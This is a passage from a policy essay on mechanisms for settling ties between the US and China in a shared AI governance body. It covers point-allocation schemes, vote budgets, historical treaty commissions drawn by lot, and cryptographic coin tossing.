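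If B instead puts 60 points on testing and 40 on reporting, both states care more about testing. If A decides testing and B decides reporting, A gets 80 points and B gets 40. If they swap, A gets 20 and B gets 60. Either way, the state that doesn't decide testing would have preferred the coin tosses. The states might find a division they both prefer to the coin tosses by splitting testing into smaller subjects, such as tests for hacking and tests for biological weapons, if they rank those differently.

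When the two states share priorities, they also have a reason to exaggerate. If the rule gives each subject to the state that puts more points on it, B can take testing from A by claiming to value it at 81. A can reply with 90, and the bidding ends with both claiming 100. In the original example, B has nothing to gain from such a claim, because it would win testing, which it values at 30, and lose reporting, which it values at 70.

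The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised a fuller version of this point system, which the New York University website *Adjusted Winner* explains. The two sides assign their points in secret, and each subject first goes to the side that put more points on it. The side with the higher total then hands over subjects, or parts of them, until the totals are equal, starting with the subject where the ratio of its points to the other side's is smallest. The sides never have to split more than one subject.

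In the example, A starts with 80 points and B with 70. If A gives up a share *p* of testing, the totals are equal when 80(1 − *p*) = 70 + 30*p*, so *p* is 1/11 and each side gets 72.7. B could, for example, write the rules for one of eleven equally important kinds of test, though a testing regime is an odd thing to divide. The website suggests that a mediator tell the sides how large the two shares will be, but not who gets which, which gives both sides a reason to define the shares fairly.

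One side can exploit Adjusted Winner if it knows what the other will write. Suppose A knows that B will honestly put 30 on testing. A can claim to value testing at only 31 and reporting at 69. A still wins testing but appears to be far behind, so B has to hand over 28% of reporting as well. B can do the same by claiming 79 for testing and 21 for reporting.

| | True points to A | True points to B |
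|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Only A misstates | 85.6 | 50.4 |
| Only B misstates | 50.3 | 81.1 |
| Both misstate | 27.3 | 27.3 |

When both sides misstate their points, each wins the subject it cares about less, and both do much worse than they would with a coin toss. An honest side is partly protected because it always gets at least half its points. The website argues that manipulation is rarely a practical problem because one side seldom knows the other's points that exactly. That may be true of most divorces, but two governments that spend heavily on spying on each other could easily be overconfident about what they know. The result in the last row requires only that both sides believe they know the other's points.

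The procedure's best-known diplomatic examples are reconstructions. One, on the website, covers the Panama Canal negotiations and uses points that the decision analyst Howard Raiffa published for ten issues. Panama and the United States would each have received 66 points, with the United States winning on its defence rights, for instance, and Panama on compensation. In *Camp David*, Brams and Togman (1996) show how Egypt and Israel could have used the procedure in 1978. These examples show that real disputes can contain trades that benefit both sides, but they can't show that governments would reveal their priorities to find them. According to the website, the sides must also first agree on what the issues are and what winning each one means, which might take up most of a negotiation between two rival governments.

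### Rationing strong objections

Giving each state the final say in fixed domains suits priorities that stay the same. If which state cares more changes from one dispute to the next, it may work better to limit how often each can insist on its position.

Asking each side how much it cares about a decision doesn't work, because both will always answer "a great deal". *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that asking becomes useful when many decisions are linked. Suppose states A and B disagree on twelve decisions, and each must mark exactly six as important and six as minor. If only one state marks a decision as important, that state gets its way. A coin toss settles the rest. If A marks a minor decision as important, it has to mark an important one as minor, so it becomes more likely to win the one it cares less about and less likely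 to win the other. As long as A can't guess B's marks, it does best by marking truthfully.

Suppose winning an important question is worth 2 points and winning a minor one is worth 1. If a coin decides every question, each side averages 0.75 points per question. If both sides mark the questions honestly, each wins three-quarters of its important questions and a quarter of its minor ones, so it averages 0.875 points, a sixth more. The marks match on about half the questions, though, so the body would still need a coin or some other tie-breaker for those.

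The quota sometimes forces a state to lie. If A thinks eight of the twelve questions are important, it has to mark two of those as minor. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that such distortions fade as the number of decisions, *K*, grows. The shortfall from the ideal result shrinks roughly in line with 1/√*K*, so four times as many decisions would roughly halve it. Zachary Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for two bargainers in which the shortfall disappears much faster. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of near-truthful behaviour, but the main result still holds.

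The theorem rests on assumptions that are doubtful for two rival powers. It assumes that the decisions are copies of the same problem and that each side's feelings about one are independent of its feelings about the others. Whoever sets the quota must also know how often each side is likely to feel strongly. In a crisis over Taiwan, either government might consider all twelve questions important, and a quota of six would then force it to misreport how much it cares about half of them.

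A self-judging security exception would also be a problem, because it would let a government opt out of individual results. Jackson and Sonnenschein allow each participant to reject the whole set of results after seeing them, but not to reject individual ones. If participants could pick and choose, some could gain by lying first and then opting out wherever the lie had hurt them, so the mechanism would need changing.

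### Saving votes for later

A US–China body would probably face disputes one at a time. Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, proposes giving each committee member one vote per meeting, which the member can use or save for later. She had the European Union in mind, where a country might want extra weight when a basic interest is at stake but should give up some later influence in exchange.

Suppose A and B disagree at two meetings. The importance of each dispute to each state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a state learns how important the second dispute is to it only when that dispute comes up. At the first meeting, each state can cast its vote or save it. At the second, each casts all its remaining votes. A coin toss breaks ties. Casella shows that a state should vote at the first meeting if the dispute is of above-average importance to it, here more than 0.5, and otherwise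 save its vote.

If both do this, each wins three-quarters of the first-meeting disputes that matter more than average to it and a quarter of the others. The total importance of the disputes a state wins over both meetings is then 0.5625 on average, compared with 0.5 from two coin tosses. This gain of one-eighth comes entirely from the first meeting, because neither state has any reason to hold back at the last. Casella proves that storable votes also beat ordinary votes for two voters over longer series of meetings. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested the system in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, and people got close to the predicted gains without following the exact strategies that theory recommends.

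In Casella's model, both voters know how many votes the other has left, but neither chooses when a dispute arises. An AI laboratory, however, can choose when to release an AI model. If A had just used its saved votes to delay one release, B's laboratory could bring forward the model that A would most want to stop. *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control* (Casella, 2008) provides some reassuring evidence from a version where each member has one bonus vote and the chair sets the order of business. In the experiments, control of the order made almost no difference to what subjects earned. But the subjects had trouble working out the cleverer strategies, and a government could pay people to find them.

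### An experiment with two opposed sides

*A simple mechanism for resolving conflict* (Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, 2010) reports the closest test of a vote budget for a two-sided body. The experiment had nine sessions, each with 18 students, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In each of 50 rounds, the computer paired students at random and gave them opposed goals on two, three or six issues, depending on the session. Each student's values for the issues added up to 600 euro cents, and the partner did not know them. Each student then spread six votes over the issues. Whoever put more votes on an issue won it and earned its value, and a coin toss settled ties.

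Deciding every issue by coin toss would have earned each student an average of 300 cents a round. For each way of playing, the table shows the gain over that average as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Share of the possible gain | 2 issues | 3 issues | 6 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategies in theory | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| What the students achieved | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Simulation: the student who ranks an issue higher wins it | 74% | 84% | 93% |
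| Simulation: random votes, but never fewer on a more valued issue | 71% | 74% | 75% |

The students did well even though many of them were far from playing the best strategy. With two issues, the best strategy is to put all six votes on the more valuable one. About 40% did so in the first round and almost 90% in the last. Voting in proportion to true values became less common as they gained experience, which is a problem for any procedure that relies on people allocating points honestly. With six issues, honest rankings would have done slightly better than the students' actual votes. Two governments might therefore get most of the benefit by ranking their disputes, which is easier to explain to a minister than a voting strategy, but the simulation assumes the rankings are honest.

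The students earned a lot but missed some good trades. With six issues, a third of the outcomes could have been changed to make at least one student better off without hurting the other. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer give a two-issue example in which both students care more about the second issue. One student values the issues at 50 and 550, the other at 250 and 350. Both put all their votes on the second issue, so both issues tie and each student can expect 300 from the coin tosses. Giving the second issue to the first student and the first issue to the other would raise the total from 600 to 800, but the other student would get only 250 and would prefer the coin tosses.

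The original A and B would do well under these rules. A would put all its votes on testing and score 80 points, B would put all its votes on reporting and score 70, and neither could gain by voting differently. The two governments' priorities may overlap more than the students' did, since the computer drew each student's values independently. Washington and Beijing might both put all their votes on the rules for the strongest models. The governments would also remember every vote, whereas the students met a new partner in each round.

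### How drug companies share the final say

Companies that develop a drug together often run the project through a joint steering committee on which each company has one vote. Many of the contracts are public because companies listed in the United States have to file important agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under a typical contract, a tied vote goes to senior executives. If they can't agree within a few weeks, the company that the contract puts in charge of that matter decides. For example, the company running a clinical trial might have the final say on its design, and each company might have the final say on how to market the drug in its own territory.

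These contracts usually limit that power. A company typically cannot use its final say to amend the contract, add to the other company's costs or duties without consent, or declare that the other has broken the agreement. On some matters neither company has the final say, so nothing changes until both agree.

A US–China agreement could include most of these limits. If A had the final say on testing, it could write the tests, but it could not rule that B had cheated on them or rewrite the agreement to give itself more power. The limit on costs is harder to copy, because B's laboratories would have to spend time and money on almost every new test. The two states could agree on a ceiling in advance, perhaps 30 days of testing per model, and let A choose the tests within it.

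The companies have two advantages over the governments. They usually share in the drug's success, so a company that uses its final say badly also hurts itself. A, by contrast, would share few of B's losses from a delayed release and might even welcome them. The companies can also take a contract dispute to a court, or to an arbitrator whose ruling a court will enforce.

### What the Board of Trade divides

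The United States and China kept most of their hardest disputes out of the Board of Trade they set up in 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit in Beijing, the board manages trade in "non-sensitive goods". Liu concluded in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that this seemed to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls outside the board's work.

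The board divides the topics the governments may discuss but gives neither government the final say on any of them. USTR's *Request for Comments on the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026) calls the board a "channel for discussions" and says the two sides would identify products and agree on which tariffs to change. If they disagree about a product, its tariff presumably stays the same.

By September each side had a list of goods for lower tariffs, worth about $30 billion in 2024 imports. Rhodium Group's *All Fun and Games?* found that the American list had 77 items, mostly consumer goods such as toys, while the Chinese one had 1,619, including farm products, coal and medical devices. The Chinese list did not include soybeans, crude oil, semiconductors or aircraft parts, and more than half of its items were goods that China had not bought from the United States in 2025. The governments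 would face the same difficulty with AI, since a state could receive many decision domains that were worth very little.

The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council*, 2026). An agricultural working group met in Beijing ten days later (Xinhua, *China, U.S. hold first agricultural working group meeting under Board of Trade*, 2026). Trump has credited the board with bringing "greater balance" to trade (Renshaw and Singh, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*, 2026), but he said so less than a week after its first meeting.

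An AI body could start the same way, with an agenda limited to published models and the format of incident notices. The two governments could probably agree to that fairly quickly. The limited agenda would not help resolve a tie over an unreleased model, because it would exclude such models.

Even a modest boundary between sensitive and non-sensitive goods takes work to draw. In June USTR asked the public how the board should decide whether to change the list of non-sensitive goods. Rare earths, the metals that many electronics and weapons need, were already hard to classify. Liu noted that the White House listed them among the summit's results but that China's main diplomatic account did not name them.

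### When a question crosses the boundary

Suppose state A has the final word on testing and state B on reporting computing use. A announces that a laboratory must disclose how much computing a model used during its test. A calls this a testing rule, and B calls it a reporting rule. The body is tied again if each state can define its own domain, because both will claim the question, or if both must agree on whose domain it belongs to.

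The agreement could return any disputed or unlisted question to an ordinary joint vote. This would protect each state from the other's gradually expanding its domain, but it would also let either escape an unwelcome decision by claiming that the question falls outside the other's domain. Alternatively, an umpire could decide which domain the question belongs to, much as the Indus treaty's neutral expert decides which questions the expert may hear. The umpire would need to see the agreement and the proposed rule, but no model weights or test logs, so secrecy would matter much less than in a dispute about a model's abilities. The stakes would still be high, because the state that wins the boundary dispute also gets to decide the question.

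A state can also damage its rival's domain through decisions in its own. B could require reports only on enormous training runs, leaving A unable to tell which smaller models to test. Suppose control of testing is then worth only 40 points to A unless A also controls reporting. Reporting alone is still worth 20, and both together are worth 100. The division gives A 40 points, the same as the average from tossing a coin for each subject, which gives A an equal chance of 100, 40, 20 or 0. A therefore gains nothing from the division, even though B has followed the agreement. Point systems work only if the value of winning one subject doesn't depend on who wins another, so the two states would need to keep closely linked questions in one domain or decide them jointly.

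Priorities will also change as AI does. Suppose A discovers a large training run that nobody reported, and now puts 60 points on reporting and 40 on testing. A gets 40 points from its old domain, testing, less than it would expect from coin tosses. B still gets 70 and has no reason to renegotiate. If the domains lapsed every two years, B would have something to lose by refusing. But both states now care more about reporting than testing, so they have less to trade. Adjusted Winner would give A all of testing and 23% of reporting, and each side would get about 54 points.

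Vote budgets adapt more easily because each state can use its next votes on whatever worries it most by then. They work poorly when one decision matters more than all the others combined. State A might accept losing half its disputes over incident notices, but a government that believes a release could cause a catastrophe will not allow that release just because it has no votes left.

### Accepting a rival's final word

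Dividing decisions avoids some of the difficulties that made governments reject outsiders. The two sides don't have to choose an umpire or show a third party any secrets unless they dispute the boundary between their decisions. A could write testing rules without seeing B's model, but A would still need inspectors, an umpire or a panel to check that B's laboratory had followed them.

Decisions within a domain have to be binding, because a state that could reopen them by objecting would bring back the tie. Under division by territory, this burdens neither state, since each is bound only by its own choices. Under division by subject, B's government would have to make its companies obey A's rules. B could refuse, and A would probably respond by ignoring B's rules on reporting. Each state has a reason to respect the other's domain because it could lose its own, but only while both domains are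 worth keeping.

Security is the largest obstacle. The United States would surely be even less willing to cede security decisions to China than to WTO panels, and China would be very unlikely to let Washington decide when a Chinese laboratory may release a model. The closest exception is the 2022 agreement on audit inspections, but it concerned only company accounts, and China accepted it to protect its companies' American listings. For frontier AI, each government might let the other have the final say on the wording of a shared glossary or the tasks in a test of published models. Vote budgets could cover a wider range of small disputes, but either government would probably insist on excluding the release of its own strongest models.

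## Settling a tie by lot

If neither government will accept a decision by its rival or an outsider, they could leave the matter to chance. A coin toss could settle the outcome itself, with heads meaning a hold and tails meaning release. Alternatively, they could draw lots to choose which side decides, who serves as umpire, or what procedure to follow. A government that loses a draw over the outcome has lost the dispute, while one that dislikes the umpire drawn can still argue its case.

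### An even chance in the invented case

Suppose a fair coin toss settles a tie over State B's model. B must hold the model for 90 days if the coin lands heads, and may release it at once if it lands tails. State A values the hold at 10 points and immediate release at 0, and B values them the other way round, so each expects 5 points from the toss. Restricted release is worth 7 points to A and 6 to B, so both would rather agree on it than toss the coin. These scores already reflect how each state feels about risk.

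With an umpire, A and B refused to settle because each overestimated its chances. Their chances are much harder to overestimate with a fair coin, because both sides know they are 50% and neither can improve them by hiring better lawyers or engineers.

The two sides have to settle before the toss, because the winner will have no reason to accept 6 or 7 points afterwards. The agreement could leave two weeks between the tied vote and the toss, during which B is barred from releasing the model. Even then, the coin helps only if some compromise is worth more than 5 points to each side. If restricted release were worth 4 to B, B would prefer the toss.

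### What an even chance costs

A state with a baseless claim is as likely to win the toss as a state with a good one. Suppose B's next model is ordinary, but A wants to delay it because B is a competitor. If A can force a vote and then a toss, it can expect to gain 5 points without any evidence. B might give in before the toss and accept restricted release, losing 4 points over a model that nobody thinks is dangerous. If A challenged ten such models and B never gave in, A could expect five holds, or 450 days of delay.

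The agreement could limit each side to, say, two tosses a year. A would then save them for the models it most wanted to delay, which might not be the most dangerous ones.

A penalty for losing would work less well. If A loses *c* points whenever the toss goes against it, a challenge is worth (10 − *c*)/2 to A on average, so A will keep filing until the penalty exceeds 10 points. But a well-founded challenge has the same even chance, so a penalty that stopped baseless claims would stop good ones too. To separate them, somebody would have to check before the toss that the claim was at least arguable. That brings back the problem of access to the model, although a lenient check might need only the laboratory's published test results.

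The odds can be uneven. In this case, both states prefer restricted release as long as the chance of a hold is between 40% and 70%. But if they negotiated the odds in each dispute, they could tie over those too, so they would need a formula. For example, the chance of a hold could rise steadily from zero for a model that solves 80 of the 200 test tasks to 100% for one that solves 120. With a fixed threshold of 100 tasks, a single task can determine whether B waits 90 days. With the formula, one more task adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a hold, which is worth only a quarter of a point to A, so both sides have less reason to fight over it. The drawback is that a model that solved 115 tasks would still have a one in eight chance of avoiding the hold.

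An even gamble looks much worse to a government that fears a catastrophe. Suppose each disputed release has a 1% chance of causing one, and a hold would remove the danger. Settling ten such disputes by coin toss would leave about a 5% chance of at least one catastrophe. A government that found this intolerable would not sign the agreement. If it had already signed and then lost a toss, it might well break the agreement to prevent what it saw as a possible disaster. B could feel the same way if it thought a 90-day delay would make it lose a decisive military lead.

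The two governments could exclude grave questions from the lottery, but they might disagree about which questions are grave. If either could declare a question too grave, the exclusion would work like a self-judging security exception, and a state could use it whenever it did not want to risk losing. If both had to agree that a question was grave, they could tie over that too. A list of excluded questions, written when they sign, would avoid both problems. But the list would probably include the release of the strongest models, and a tie over such a release would then lead to the default outcome.

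### Drawing the side that decides

When there are more than two options, each state can rank them on a ballot. Somebody then draws one of the two ballots, and its top option wins. Theorists call this random dictatorship. In the invented case, it gives the same odds as the coin, an even chance of a hold or immediate release.

Neither state can gain by lying about its preferences. A's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then A gets whatever it ranked first, so it should rank its true favourite first. This is an advantage over shortlists and point systems, which can reward lying.

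Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules under which each voter ranks a fixed list of options and the ballots determine each option's probability of winning. He proved that any such rule that never rewards a false ranking must be a random mixture of two types of rule, those where only one voter's ballot counts and those where only two of the options can win.

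A body could use the second type by drawing two options at random and voting between them. A and B rank their three options in opposite orders, so every vote would tie and they would need a coin toss to settle it. Each option would win a third of the time, giving A 5.7 points on average and B 5.3. Both do slightly better than with random dictatorship because the compromise sometimes wins.

But this rule has two faults. It can choose an option that both states dislike, if the list includes one. A state can also improve its chances by adding near-copies of its favourite. If A added a 91-day hold to the list, the chance of a long hold would rise from a third to a half. Avoiding the first fault limits the choice of rule. Gibbard credits the economist Hugo Sonnenschein with showing that, with at least three options, a rule that never rewards lying and never picks an option that everyone ranks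 below the same alternative must draw a voter at random and let that voter decide. The voters need not have equal chances of being drawn.

Random dictatorship also removes the benefit of near-copies, because they don't change the chance of drawing A's ballot. It does not stop a state from proposing an extreme option. Suppose the value of a hold continues to change linearly with its length, so that 180 days is worth 20 points to A and −10 to B. If A can add that option to the list, A expects 10 points from the draw and B expects 0, so A no longer has a reason to accept restricted release.

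B could respond by proposing to exempt its laboratories from testing for a year, which might be worth 20 to B and −10 to A. Each would then expect 5 points again, but the loser of the draw would be much worse off. An extreme proposal has the same 50% chance in the draw as any other, whereas in final-offer arbitration it would be less likely to win. Gibbard's theorem assumes a fixed list of options, so the two governments would have to set the list, or at least the maximum length of a hold, when they write the agreement.

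Gibbard also describes a drawback of random dictatorship that affects A and B. Voters with opposite favourites may all gain from choosing a middle option instead of holding the draw, but random dictatorship never chooses it. Restricted release is such an option, since it is worth 70% as much as a hold to A and 60% as much as immediate release to B, and each has only a 50% chance of getting its favourite. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, the only rule that never rewards lying and never misses such a gain is to let the same voter decide every time. No rival would accept that, so A and B have to find their compromise by bargaining before the draw.

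Gibbard's ballots don't let a voter rank two options equally. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that random dictatorship cannot in general keep its good properties when voters may be indifferent between options. With only two voters, however, there is a simple solution. If the state whose ballot is drawn likes two options equally, the other state chooses between them.

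The two states could also draw once to decide who settles the first dispute, and then take turns. That would guarantee each of them half the decisions, but B's laboratory could wait for B's turn before releasing a model. Drawing again for each dispute would prevent this, because the laboratory couldn't know in advance which state would decide.

### The Jay Treaty commissions

Britain and the United States drew umpires by lot in the 1790s. Their 1794 *Treaty of Amity, Commerce and Navigation*, usually called the Jay Treaty, set up three joint commissions. Each side appointed the same number of commissioners, who then had to agree on one more. If they couldn't, each side proposed one person and the commissioners drew one of the two names by lot.

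One commission had to decide which river the two countries had meant by the "St. Croix" when they agreed on a border in 1783. It had one commissioner from each side, and within about a week they agreed on a third, the American Egbert Benson. All three signed the decision in October 1798, and both governments accepted it (King and Graham, 1996, *Origins of Modern International Arbitration*). The prospect of drawing lots may have encouraged the two commissioners to agree on Benson, but he was also related to the British commissioner and had grown up in his family (Schwarzenberger, 1978, *Present-Day Relevance of the Jay Treaty Arbitrations*).

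The other two commissions each had two members from each side and needed a fifth, but the members could not agree on one. In Philadelphia in May 1797, the commissioners put two slips of paper in an urn, and an American commissioner drew the one for the British candidate.

| | Philadelphia commission | London commission |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | British merchants' unpaid American debts | American ships and cargoes that Britain had seized |
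| Fifth member, drawn by lot | John Guillemard, British | John Trumbull, American |
| Majority | Three British to two Americans | Three Americans to two British |
| Eventual payment | $2.66 million by the United States | $11.65 million by Britain |

Commissioners in both cities disagreed about whether a majority could legally decide which claims their commission had the power to hear. The British majority in Philadelphia and the American majority in London both thought it could, and the other country's commissioners disagreed in each case. Schwarzenberger concludes that the commissioners' legal opinions followed their views of the national interest, and that having a majority of their own nationality hardened those opinions.

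The Philadelphia majority also ruled that British creditors did not have to try the American courts first. The two Americans then walked out. Under the treaty, the commission could act only if at least one commissioner from each side was present, so their absence stopped its work on claims of about $25 million. The American government did not order them back or replace them.

The British government responded differently when its own commissioners were outvoted in London. The Lord Chancellor called their doubts about the commission's power "absurd", and the foreign secretary told them to decide every question according to their consciences. But Britain considered the American walkout in Philadelphia a breach of the treaty and withdrew its London commissioners in reprisal. This delayed more than 400 claims for two and a half years. In 1802 the two governments agreed that the United States would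 pay a lump sum in place of the Philadelphia awards. The London commission then resumed work and finished in 1804.

The lots decided who would sit on the commissions and, in practice, which country would win the votes. The treaty did not require either side to nominate its own citizens, but each had a good reason to, since a neutral nominee would have wasted the advantage of winning the draw. Schwarzenberger thinks the governments knew that a lottery was a poor method but regarded it as "the lesser evil" compared with leaving the disputes unsettled during a major war.

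They were also lucky that each country won one draw, since there was an even chance that one country would win both. If one had, Britain would have had either no commission to suspend in reprisal or a majority in both cities, and the country that lost both draws would probably have had little reason to stay.

If A and B each nominated a loyal umpire and drew one of the two to settle all their disputes, the loser of the draw could expect to lose every close case. With a new draw for each of ten disputes, a state would have about a 5% chance of losing eight or more. Separate draws would also give the loser of one dispute a reason to stay for the next.

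In the Treaty of Ghent, which ended their next war in 1814, Britain and the United States replaced the lot with a neutral government that would settle the commissioners' disagreements. King and Graham describe how the two countries asked the king of the Netherlands about part of the Canadian border, and how the US Senate rejected the compromise he recommended. The two countries did not settle that border until 1842, so dropping the lot had not made the losing side any more willing to accept the result.

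### Drawing from a list of outsiders

A lot is less risky if every name in the urn belongs to an outsider. The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1907), which the second Hague peace conference adopted, has a rule of this kind. Its preamble names the American president and the Chinese emperor among the heads of state who agreed to it. Article 45 provides for a tribunal of five when the two sides can't agree on its members:

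1. Each side appoints two arbitrators, only one of whom may be its own citizen or its own nominee to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's standing list.
2. The four arbitrators choose an umpire.
3. If they split evenly, the two sides agree on a third country, which chooses.
4. If they can't agree on a country, each side picks one, and those two countries choose together.
5. If those two countries haven't agreed within two months, each names two candidates from the standing list, and a lot decides between the four.

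None of the four candidates may be a citizen of either side or one of its nominees to the list. The countries that A and B pick might still favour candidates sympathetic to the side that picked them, but a sympathetic candidate from a third country is likely to be more independent than one of that side's own officials. The convention uses the same steps to form commissions of inquiry, unless the two sides agree otherwise. It also has a shorter version for simpler cases. Each side names one arbitrator, and if the two arbitrators can't agree on an umpire, each proposes two candidates. Britain and the United States adopted the shorter version for a set of money claims in 1910.

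The longer procedure would be slow for AI, since the wait before the lot could use up two-thirds of a 90-day hold. Article 45 also has no fallback if a government appoints no arbitrators or refuses to pick a country, so a government could stop the process before it reaches the lot.

Newer trade agreements turn to a lot sooner. Under the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, two governments in a dispute have 15 days to agree on a panel chair. If they fail, a lot decides which of them picks the chair, and the winner may not pick its own citizen. Under the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, an official can draw the whole panel by lot from lists that the two sides wrote in advance. The chair comes from a list of people from neither side.

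These draws work only if the lists exist. The earlier North American agreement also provided for drawing lots, but the governments had no working list when Mexico brought a case over sugar. Mexico complained that the United States had blocked the panel by refusing to help appoint it. A US–China agreement should therefore take effect only once both governments have filled in the list.

### Tossing a coin with someone you don't trust

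Two officials in the same room can draw slips from an urn, as the commissioners did in Philadelphia. If they are in different cities, or each suspects the other of tampering with the urn, they can use cryptography. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple who want to flip a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. In his solution, one of them picks a secret number and sends the other a scrambled version. The other guesses a hidden property of the number, such as whether it is odd or even, before the first reveals it.

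A and B could use a version in which both do the same thing:

1. Each state picks a very long random number and keeps it secret.
2. Each writes its own name in front of the number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the number, or find a second number that fits it.
3. Once both fingerprints are public, the states reveal their numbers.
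4. Each state checks that the other's number matches the fingerprint.
5. They add the two numbers. An even total means a hold, and an odd total means release.

If A's number were 7 and B's were 12, the total would be 19 and B could release its model. In practice, the numbers would need about 80 digits, because B could find a short one by fingerprinting every possibility until one matched. The names in front stop B from copying A's fingerprint and later repeating A's number, which would make the total even every time.

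B has to fix its number before seeing A's, so if A's number is truly random, the total is equally likely to be odd or even whatever B does. The same is true the other way round, so each state needs to trust only its own source of random numbers.

The remaining weakness is that one side has to reveal last. Suppose A reveals its number, and B sees that it has lost and claims that its computer has failed. If they start again, B gets a second chance and wins three-quarters of the time overall. The computer scientist Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties exchanging messages can never remove this problem completely. Over *r* rounds, a cheat who quits at the right moment can shift the odds by at least 1/(8*r* + 2), which is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, explains Cleve's result and presents a method that comes within roughly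 a factor of two of that limit.

A and B can avoid most of this difficulty, because Cleve's proof allows for a cheat who might want either result, and each of them wants only one. They could agree that if a state doesn't reveal its number by the deadline, it loses the toss. B would then gain nothing by staying silent. The two states would still need a way to tell a refusal from a broken connection, perhaps by having officials from both present at each end.

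That rule always produces a winner, but it can't make the loser comply. Blum relied on a court to force an unwilling party to finish. No court could do that to B, whose laboratory could release the model the same afternoon.

### Would either government accept a lottery?

The five tests that help predict what the two governments would tolerate give different answers depending on what they draw.

| | Draw the outcome | Draw the side that decides | Draw the umpire |
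|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Pointless unless binding | Pointless unless binding | Binding or advisory |
| Choice of decider | There is nobody to choose | Each side has an agreed chance | Each side can supply names |
| Secrets | None | None | The umpire must see some evidence |
| Ways to block or leave | Ignore the result | Ignore the winner's choice | Supply no names, or withhold evidence |
| Security | A state may have to accept a risk because of bad luck | A rival may decide | An outsider may decide |

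The greatest advantage of a lottery is that both sides can keep their secrets. B would not have to show anyone its model, test logs or training methods, and A would not have to share its classified benchmark. But a lottery also ignores evidence that could help when the dispute has a right answer. If A and B disagree about whether a model crosses a threshold, a coin toss would be wrong half the time, so even a mediocre test with 70% accuracy would be better.

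A lottery also spares the loser some embarrassment. The Soviet Union took six years to admit that its Siberian radar broke a treaty, partly to avoid losing face. A state that loses a coin toss admits nothing, and the result sets no precedent for the next dispute. The United States has objected to outsiders second-guessing its judgement of its own security, which a coin toss does not do. But this may be little comfort to the loser, who would have to accept the same result as if a panel had ruled against it.

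The main objection is that a government owes its public a reason for decisions about safety. If an accident followed a release, a minister could hardly justify the release by citing a coin toss. Gibbard called the rules that his theorem allows "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. An American company that had to delay a model because of a coin toss might also sue, since American courts can overturn arbitrary decisions by government agencies, although they often defer to the government on foreign affairs.

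People accept lotteries for some important public decisions. In January 2018 Virginia settled a tied election by drawing a name from a bowl, which gave Republicans control of the state's lower house by 51 seats to 49. The losing candidate conceded within a week. State law had provided for the draw before anyone knew who would need it, and the candidates had equal claims to the seat because they had equal votes. A tie between A and B is different, because two governments with equal votes may not have equally good arguments. The losing candidate in Virginia could also run again, and she won the seat the next year. A government that lost a toss over published model weights would not get a second chance.

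Both governments could more easily defend drawing lots to settle something they can revisit, such as whose wording goes into a test manual for the next six months or which side picks a panel's chair. If the result turned out badly, they could change it at the next meeting.
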